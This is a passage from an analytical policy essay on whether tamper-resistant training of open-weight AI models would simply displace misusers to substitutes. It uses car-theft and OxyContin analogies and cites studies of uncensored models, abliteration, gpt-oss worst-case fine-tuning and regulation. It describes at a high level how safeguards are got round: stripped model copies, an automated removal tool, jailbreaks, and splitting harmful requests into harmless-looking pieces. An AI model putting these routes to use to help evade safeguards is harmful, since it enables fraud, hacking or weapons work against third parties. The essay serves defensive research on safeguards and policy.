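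Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, sets out a thief's decision as a simple inequality. He steals a car if

B × (1 − p) − J × p ≥ C

where B is his payment for the car, p is the probability that the police catch him, J is the cost to him of going to jail, and C is the effort of stealing it. To take invented numbers, let B be $1,000, J $20,000 and C $500. Let p be 1% for an ordinary car and 20% for one with a transmitter, and suppose 10% of cars have one.

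If the thief can see which cars have transmitters, he avoids them. An ordinary car is worth 990 − 200 = $790 to him, which is more than his $500 of effort, so the other 90% of cars are as much at risk as before, or more. If he can't see the transmitters, every car carries the average risk:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

A car is then worth 971 − 580 = $391, so he steals none of them. In this example, secretly protecting a tenth of the cars protects all of them.

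Actual coverage in the American cities was even lower, at around 2%, but a professional thief takes the risk repeatedly. Someone who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of taking at least one with a transmitter. The signal can also lead the police to a workshop that dismantles stolen cars, and in Los Angeles police broke up 53 such workshops this way.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojack transmitters installed in central cities prevented about one car theft a year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably. The buyer received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people had a reason to buy one. A visible lock has the opposite problem, since it protects its owner but shifts some of the risk to his neighbours.

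In Mexico, Ford installed the same device in certain new models in four states and advertised it heavily, so thieves could tell which cars were likely to have it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so displacement cancelled 18% of the gain. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many of the thieves wanted parts for a particular Ford and couldn't get them from another make of car.

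Estimates like this can be fragile. In the 2008 draft of the same research, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. Even so, the published result shows that visible protection can work despite displacement. In Mexico, four-fifths of the gain remained because the nearest good substitute was in another state.

Secrecy also has limits. Lojack deters thieves because it gets them caught. A hidden device that only stopped the engine would delay a thief by a few minutes, and he could then try the next car. Thieves also have to know that such devices exist to be deterred by them, and they may learn to recognise the protected cars. The Dutch immobiliser was invisible from the street, but thieves could tell a car's age from its number plate and could recognise old models, such as the Peugeot 205, that had never had an immobiliser as standard.

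### When the substitute is worse

In the car cases, thieves who switched usually targeted another car, so h_B was probably close to h_A. The break-even ratio is above 1 whenever anyone gives up, so these safeguards were very unlikely to have increased total harm, however many thieves switched. The benefit depended on how many thieves gave up, which depended on coverage and on how much more effort the remaining targets required.

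The more dangerous the substitute, the more people have to stop for the safeguard to break even. Heroin users are about 3.3 times as likely as recreational painkiller users to die of an overdose in a given year, by Evans and colleagues' rough estimates. The break-even q/s is then 2.3, so more than two people have to stop for each one who switches to heroin. That is hard to achieve in a group that includes many addicted people, who are among the least likely to stop. If some people switch to something no worse than the original product, h_B is an average over all the substitutes, and fewer people have to stop. For instance, if half of the switchers go to heroin and half to a pill as dangerous as the original, the average risk is about 2.2 times the original risk, and the safeguard breaks even if 1.2 people stop for each one who switches.

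## What else can someone who misuses AI turn to, and do they switch?

A misuser who can't remove a hardened model's safety training can download a different open-weight model, keep using an old one, find a copy whose refusals someone else has removed, trick a closed model into helping, or do without AI. Researchers have counted and tested many of these substitutes, but they know much less about how many people switch between them.

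### Models that nobody had to strip

The easiest substitute is a model that never had much of a safeguard. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for such models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. They started with 1,218 models they had labelled "uncensored", meaning without effective safeguards. They then used a program to trace other models that came from these or from the same kinds of training data, and identified 11,598 uncensored models in all. The 84 they tested answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

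The uncensored models were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. The ten most popular account for about 85 million of those downloads, and most of the ten are ordinary releases that nobody had tampered with. One version of Mistral 7B, which the French company released in 2023 without any moderation, had almost 20 million. The total is a poor guide to the number of misusers, because many people download such models for honest work and one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly. But it does show that many copies of older, unprotected models are already out of their developers' reach.

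Some recent models can also be misused without tampering, at least for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models in July 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. These were test exercises, and a model might be more likely to refuse to help with a real attack. But a defence that makes refusals permanent can't help with requests that the model doesn't already refuse.

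### Copies with the refusals removed

When refusals do get in the way of misuse, someone has often already published a version of the model without them. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these 8,164 times, mostly as compressed files that run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

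A misuser who wants a stripped copy of a particular model can usually find one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten open-weight models and found that stripped copies of nine were already public.

The copies are also hard to remove. One account that had published 936 repackaged models has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files, but 10a Labs reports that other copies are still circulating. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting sites as well. Hugging Face had flagged only 17% of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

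About 41% of the files in the 10a Labs collection of stripped models have three to eight billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Someone who needs expert help would have to look for a stronger model.

### How far behind the substitutes are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

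The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also uses Epoch AI's data. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which wrote the risk framework with Concordia AI. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The shorter figure comes from tasks that each test a specific skill, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

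All these figures depend on the choice of test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more heavily towards the public tests. If so, the substitutes are somewhat worse in practice than the headline figures suggest.

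People also disagree about how much a gap of a few months matters. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model. AISI instead treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI's view seems more reasonable, since a defender can fix a lot in six months, but it also implies that the benefit of restricting a model is temporary.

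### The gap that matters for hardening

For tamper resistance, the relevant gap is the one between a hardened open-weight model and the best unhardened one, and Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of it. If Moonshot had made Kimi K3.1 Pro impossible to strip, a misuser could have fallen back on Ergo, which was

177 − 93 = 84 days

further behind. This is the most he would have lost, because there may be other models between the two. If Amazon had hardened Ergo instead, he could have used Kimi, which is better, and lost nothing. A single developer can therefore make misusers accept a weaker model only if its own model is the best one available, and in this case the loss would have been less than three months of progress. If several leading developers hardened their models, the loss would be larger.

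Something like this has already happened with hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. But GLM-5.3 was already available. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Moonshot's decision could still have prevented some harm if Kimi would otherwise have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If not, the decision mainly affected which company's model an attacker would choose.

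The best substitute is not equally available to everyone, however. Maier reports that Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory, compared with about 4 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights. A misuser with an ordinary computer can't run Kimi at home, so for him the realistic home-run substitute is much more than three months behind.

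Someone who misuses AI can instead rent access to an open-weight model, often cheaply, from one of the many companies that host them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models of similar ability, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A hosting company can monitor its customers and refuse to run models whose safety training has been removed, but some companies openly sell uncensored models. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned its own uncensored model and sold access to it alongside mainstream closed models.

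### Closed models, search engines and experts

Closed models are the most capable substitute, but the misuser has to get past the company's safeguards every time he uses one. He might use a jailbreak, or split a harmful project into questions that look harmless on their own. The company may notice and ban him, a risk he doesn't face with the open-weight substitutes.

Search engines and human experts were available long before language models. How well they replace a model depends on the task. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its models did much worse than biologists with doctorates at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but a model it had fine-tuned for harm beat the experts' score on long written questions about biological threats. A willing expert would therefore replace a model better in some parts of a biological attack than in others. But an expert can refuse or report the person who asked,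 and may be much harder to find than a model.

Ordinary criminals may not need a substitute for AI. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that opportunistic attackers still succeed with software flaws that are years old, and won't do extra work unless they have to. He bases this opinion on experience rather than measurement. If he is right, attackers of this kind who lost access to an AI model would often go back to methods that already work.

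### Marginal risk

The existence of substitutes is the reason for assessing a model by its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for doing this. They thought that people who disagreed about the dangers of open-weight models were often examining different parts of the problem and making different assumptions. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an assessment has six steps:

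1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Consider how difficult it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

For phishing, for example, the second step would include the emails criminals already write without AI, and the third would include spam filters. A model that writes better phishing emails adds little risk if filters catch them as often as emails written without AI. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk in several areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

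The idea also sets a limit on what tamper-resistant training can achieve. Let H₀ be the total harm if a developer keeps a model private, H₁ the harm if it releases the model with ordinary safeguards, and H₂ the harm if it releases a hardened version. The marginal risk of the ordinary release is

M = H₁ − H₀

and hardening prevents H₁ − H₂. Releasing a hardened model will not usually leave the world safer than releasing nothing, so H₂ is at least as large as H₀. It follows that

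H₁ − H₂ ≤ H₁ − H₀ = M

Hardening a model can't prevent more harm than its ordinary release would have added. A developer who argues that a release is safe because equally good models are already available also implies that hardening the model would prevent little harm. The main exception is a model that helps defenders so much that its hardened release would reduce harm.

The limit applies to a developer acting alone, though. Suppose two companies are each about to release an equally capable model, and total harm will be 100 units if neither does and 130 if either or both do (the numbers are invented). Once either company has released its model, the marginal risk of the other's is zero. Each company can correctly say that hardening its own model would prevent nothing if the other company doesn't harden its model too, but hardening both could prevent up to 30 units of harm.

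### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of comparison in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Developers had usually tested only the version they planned to publish, which is weak evidence of what a determined misuser could turn it into.

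The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to answer biology questions well using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking challenges from competitions.

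They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a misuser might get out of a closed model by tricking it. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's own biology tests.

| What the test measures | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
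|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference | Worse |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better than all three | Worse |

SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

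The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, so removing its refusals made no difference there.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing OpenAI's weights might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not "significantly advance the frontier". This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them.

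The researchers did not fine-tune the three rival models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so a misuser could probably have got more out of the rivals than their scores suggest. That would make the real difference between them and gpt-oss smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the conclusion above.

Other weaknesses work in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues compared only test scores, and they acknowledge that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune, or by making fewer things up. A convenient model might attract people who would not have bothered with a difficult one. The comparison with o3 also leaves out OpenAI's ability to monitor and withdraw a closed model. The tests measure ability, so they cover the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework much better than the steps about defences.

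Given the limit above, hardening gpt-oss would have prevented little in areas where an existing open-weight model was just as good. It could have mattered more for solving laboratory problems, where gpt-oss beat competing models even without harmful fine-tuning.

### Small steps that add up

A little arithmetic shows how quickly small marginal risks can accumulate. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and ten models in a row each add 4%. Every one of them passes, but the total risk has risen by a factor of

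1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48

or 48%. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since that test. In 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could complete its simulated network attacks unaided. By July 2026, AISI was testing open-weight models on a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. One of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025. The two organisations used different simulations, but the improvement is clear. A developer who used the 2026 models as a baseline could justify releasing a model that would have looked alarming compared with those from 2025.

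### What image generators show

The best-known case of users staying with an older model followed Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, in November 2022. The company had filtered sexual images out of the model's training data. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which did not have this filter. Their old copies still worked, so they didn't have to defeat the new safeguard.

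The number of people who kept using version 1.5 would be a poor estimate of how many the filter displaced, because some stayed for other reasons. Many add-ons worked only with that version, and some artists preferred its pictures.

The evidence about criminal use is more serious but less specific. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the same. This shows that offenders prefer models they can modify and run privately, but not what they used before or what they would have done if every open-weight image model had been filtered. Some might have turned to other material or stopped, and others might have trained the missing content back into the models.

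### What criminal chatbots show

The people who sell criminal chatbots rarely build their own models. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on underground forums for writing malicious code and scams, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that was already old by then. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used uncensored open-weight models. Most offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

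About 79% of the 52 services used more than one model, and 71% also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. This makes displacement easy, because operators can switch models without disrupting customers. If a new model's safeguards are too hard to remove, the operator can keep using the old model, and customers may never learn that the safeguards worked.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models. Twenty advertised services, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private replacement for the paid ones. These posts show that some people at least consider switching from a criminal service to a model of their own, probably to save money. But 32 posts are too few to estimate how common this is, and some readers may not have followed the instructions.

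Openly shared applications suggest that convenience matters a great deal when people choose an uncensored model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications, although developers had thousands of other uncensored models to choose from. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in a popular software library, from which anyone can install it with one command.

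### What happened when stripping became easier

The nearest thing to an experiment on the difficulty of removing safeguards is a case where removal became easier rather than harder. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automated the process, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work inside. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new models with their safeguards removed each month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

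The tool accounts for much of this increase, but probably not all of it. People used it for about 54% of the new models in early 2026. If the share was similar over the whole period, they made about

338 × 0.46 ≈ 155

models a month in other ways, which is also well above the earlier average. Interest in stripped models may have been growing anyway, and developers were also releasing more models to strip.

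By contrast, the number of new applications began to rise faster several months before the tool came out. It went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to easier installation. So the supply of stripped models responded strongly to how much effort it took to make them, while their use seems to have depended more on how easy they were to run.

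If the same holds in reverse, tamper-resistant training could greatly reduce the number of stripped copies but reduce misuse much less, since most users need only one working copy. This is far from certain because the applications are a rough measure of use, three-quarters of them have no clearly malicious purpose, and people may respond differently when a task becomes harder than when it becomes easier.

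### What companies can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that people have used language models to write phishing messages and exploits. Such reports are good evidence that a particular kind of misuse happens. A company may also learn from a user's messages that the user works with a rival's model.

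AI companies' records of banned users are weak evidence about displacement, because each company sees only its own users. Suppose a company bans 100 people and later catches 20 of them with new accounts. The other 80 may have given up, opened accounts that the company hasn't noticed, moved to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model. The company's records can't show whether all 80 gave up, in which case the bans stopped 80% of the group, or all 80 found an equally good substitute, in which case the bans changed nothing.

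Several companies could narrow this range by comparing their records, but they still couldn't track anyone who moved to an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't observe what people do with weights after release.

The Talos logs, which record one person's switch to an uncensored model, come closer, but one case can't show how often people switch. It is also unclear whether that person would have gone to more trouble if the uncensored model had been harder to find.

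None of these records measures switching caused by tamper-resistant training. To measure it, researchers would need to know what misusers did before and after a developer hardened a popular model, and what similar misusers did when nobody hardened theirs. Counting stripped copies would be a start, but the count could mislead. OLMo 2 32B was the only model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* for which the study found no public stripped copy. The study produced five stripped versions itself, so the safeguards were removable, and perhaps few people had wanted a stripped copy.

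## Does the opioid comparison fit AI models, and what follows for safeguards?

OxyContin is the best-documented case of a company making a popular product harder for some of its own users to misuse. Heroin deaths rose soon afterwards. AI misuse differs from opioid misuse in ways that change the likely result, some for the better and some for the worse, so the OxyContin case is not a clear warning against tamper-resistant models. Nobody has measured displacement after the release of a tamper-resistant model, so any conclusions about AI drawn from this comparison are inferences.

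### Dependence and other motives

A person who depends on opioids soon falls ill without them. Graham and colleagues argue that the new pill made OxyContin less attractive than the alternatives to people who had been crushing or dissolving it, but did not reduce their demand for opioids. But not everyone who misused OxyContin was dependent on it. They cite survey estimates that 1.68 million Americans misused the drug in 2009, of whom only 510,000, or about 30%, had done so in the past month.

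People who misuse AI don't go into withdrawal when a model refuses a request. Some are curious, some want money, and a few want to kill. The curious will probably give up easily, while fraudsters will carry on for as long as fraud pays. So a hardened model should make a larger share of its misusers stop than the reformulated OxyContin did.

However, the people who stop may have been doing little harm. Suppose 900 casual misusers do 0.1 units of harm each and 100 determined ones do 10 units each, for a total of 1,090. If every casual misuser stops and every determined one finds an equally good substitute, the number of misusers falls by 90% but harm falls by only about 8%. A fall in the number of misusers would therefore be weak evidence that a safeguard had worked. Developers should test a safeguard mainly against the people who would do the most damage.

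### Harm to the user and harm to others

Unlike heroin, which mostly harmed the people who took it, a misused model mostly harms other people, and the amount of harm depends largely on how capable the model is. Someone who has to use a weaker model will usually write less convincing scams or get stuck sooner on a laboratory problem. If so, hardening the stronger model reduces harm even when every misuser switches to a weaker one.

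Misusers' preferences don't show that the substitute for a hardened model is less harmful. Even if someone chose the hardened model's predecessor when he could have had the substitute, the substitute may still be more harmful. Many people preferred OxyContin to heroin, though heroin was more likely to kill them.

A misuser weighs what a tool earns him against the money, effort and risk it requires, and harm to his victims may not affect his choice. Suppose a fraudster can use one model for two hours a day and cheat ten people out of $100 each, or use a clumsier one for ten hours a day and cheat fifteen people out of the same amount. He may well prefer the first, which earns him $500 an hour instead of $150. A safeguard that pushes him to the second leaves him worse off but adds five victims a day.

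A weaker model can also be more harmful in other ways. Badly written ransomware might destroy files that the attacker meant to unlock after payment, and a model that never refuses might help with crimes the user hadn't planned. These cases are probably exceptions, but only evidence about victims can show how common they are.

### Old pills and old models

The old OxyContin had almost disappeared from prescriptions by the end of 2011, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000, roughly twice 10a Labs' count, and releasing a hardened model takes none of them away. Hardening a new model denies misusers only its improvements over the models they already have. Tamper resistance therefore matters most when a model has a dangerous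 capability that no freely available model has.

Because released weights remain available, a sudden rush to dangerous substitutes is also less likely. Within months, OxyContin users lost a product they relied on, whereas misusers keep the models they already have when a developer releases a hardened one.

How long an old model remains dangerous depends on the misuse. Software companies keep fixing flaws, so a model that can only find old ones gradually becomes less useful for hacking, although better software built around it may partly offset this. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen could be just as dangerous in ten years, unless other defences improve. Tse and colleagues mention one such defence, requiring companies that make DNA to check what customers order. Durable safeguards are therefore especially valuable in biology, which is also where data filtering has the best results.

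### One manufacturer and many developers

Purdue could replace every new OxyContin pill in the United States with a single decision, and people still found Opana ER and generic oxycodone. No AI developer has that much control over the supply of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Google and IBM in the United States, and LG in South Korea. Six of the organisations reported at least briefly on curating their training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do more than they report, but coverage is probably close to zero, and partial coverage limited the benefit of car locks in Britain.

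Graham and colleagues advise policymakers to consider all the likely substitutes before a company introduces an abuse-deterrent pill. For AI, this suggests identifying the few models about as capable as the one to be hardened, and hardening them at about the same time. Developers wouldn't have to harden the thousands of weaker models, because anyone who switched to those would lose some capability. But coordinating even a few developers may be hard when they compete and answer to different governments.

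### Leaving a monitored service

A company that runs a closed model can monitor and ban misusers, but not once they move to a private copy of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace a particular harmful act to its source. People who moved from OxyContin to heroin left the prescription records but could still appear in treatment and death figures, whereas someone who runs a model at home may not appear in any records.

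Suppose a company has a 10% chance each month of catching a certain misuser. Over a year, its chance of catching him is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

but it falls to zero if he leaves in the first week because the model refuses too much. Stricter refusals on a closed model can therefore have a hidden cost. A company might sometimes do better to watch a suspicious account for a while than to ban it at once, if it can be sure that the user won't do serious harm in the meantime.

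Hardening an open-weight model doesn't make its developer lose sight of misusers, because the developer couldn't see them anyway. If some of them switch to a closed model, they become easier to catch. In this respect, tamper resistance compares well with the reformulated OxyContin, which pushed some people from a regulated product to an unregulated one.

### Patients and people who fine-tune

Pain patients could swallow the new OxyContin just as they had the old one, but tamper resistance makes it harder for honest users of open-weight models to change the weights, which they often want to do. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, gives examples from computer security. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to produce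 classifiers that check content against a safety policy. Fine-tuning also helps people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect.

A good defence would block only harmful fine-tuning, and the SEAM paper reports that its model could still learn harmless tasks. But a defence that makes the model less capable affects every user. A patient needs a doctor to change his prescription, whereas a software firm can often switch to a competitor's model within days. Honest users can therefore be displaced too, and a developer that loses them has less reason to harden its next model. This favours safeguards that cover a single field and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

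Graham and colleagues also recommend steering people who misuse opioids towards the least harmful substitutes, such as methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat addiction. The closest equivalent for AI might be supervised access to a model without refusals, for security researchers and biologists the developer has vetted. Most of these people aren't misusers, but some might otherwise make or download a stripped copy. Supervised access wouldn't satisfy people who object to refusals on principle, who could still publish stripped copies.

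### What developers could do

In August 2025, technical researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated methods for managing the risks of open-weight models. Two of the methods they considered most important were data filtering, which is meant to reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits, which are meant to measure it. They called their ratings best guesses that further research might change.

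Filtering fits the differences described above fairly well. It works best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field, and people who work outside that field lose little. However, the institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it was partly rating its own work, and it gave that rating before Rosati and colleagues found a much faster attack on the filtered models. Filtering also does not prevent misuse of a competitor's unfiltered model.

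A full-access audit gives testers the weights, so they can fine-tune the model for harm before anyone else does. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported another. It fine-tuned its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk. Four outside organisations also tested the models, but the company ran the fine-tuning study itself.

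Such a test shows where a safeguard would matter, though it doesn't itself prevent misuse. If the fine-tuned model is clearly more dangerous than any already available to download, the developer has a reason to harden it or keep it private. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after any material change to the model's training or tools. Testers also need to try methods other than fine-tuning, since Casper and colleagues point out that merging a model with others or deleting some of its weights can also weaken its safeguards.

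Staged release means giving access first to a few vetted users, then to the public through a monitored service, and only then publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes an intermediate stage in which customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then see what people try to do with the model and can still withdraw access. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, letting vetted security partners evaluate it before publishing the weights. Z.AI gives this example in its own framework, and the published model could still turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but that time is less useful if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

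Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to share a model only partly. A developer could, for instance, keep some layers on a server, but sending data back and forth slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models have.

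Each of these measures covers only one developer's models, which is the main argument for common standards. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model counts as green only if the risk would be acceptable even after someone stripped its safeguards, which is a sensible condition given how often outside testers have broken them. But the framework is voluntary and developers would classify their own models, so a single developer that ignored it could still supply everyone.

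To track misuse across models, investigators need to know which model a misuser is running. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to tell whether one comes from the other. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods struggle with models made by merging several others. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary fine-tuning or compression may erase it. The UK AI Security Institute compares such techniques to fingerprinting, which helps police even though criminals can wear gloves.

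Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that security agencies and AI safety institutes should share intelligence with each other. This would mainly help investigators track people who move between closed services.

### What the law requires

The EU's rules come closer than US state rules to requiring tamper resistance. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Providers that publish their models' weights are not exempt. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to its drafters'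 note on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The threshold is far above the size of the models in most research on tamper resistance. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which for *Deep Ignorance* gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

or about 440 times less than the threshold. The law therefore applies to models on which the best-documented defence is largely untested.

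The European Commission (2025) published the Code to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. They must also consider how they release the model. This implies a higher standard for open-weight models, but the Code doesn't specify how many steps, or how many dollars, a safeguard has to withstand. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that signatories must also test models with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, and that these methods can include fine-tuning.

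If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling it, but these would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

The Code also lets signatories consider what other models on the market can do when they assess a risk. They don't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available to download. This exemption rests on the same reasoning as marginal risk, though it doesn't cover misuse.

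Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

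California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Another law firm, DWT (2025), says smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, intended uses and usage restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an exemption, also based on marginal risk, for risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

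New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk, also a law firm, lists similar duties to disclose information, publish risk documents and report incidents. A new state office will be able to add rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer could probably comply while releasing a model with removable refusals, as long as its reports were honest. The laws may also face federal challenges, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

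### The case against requirements

A government can regulate the developers it has power over, but people can download models from anywhere. Suppose the United States required tamper-resistant training and American models lost five points on a test of general knowledge, as one model did when outside researchers applied SEAM. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, so misusers could download it instead and give up no capability. Honest firms would also have a reason to switch. American developers would lose customers, and regulators would have less influence over the models people used.

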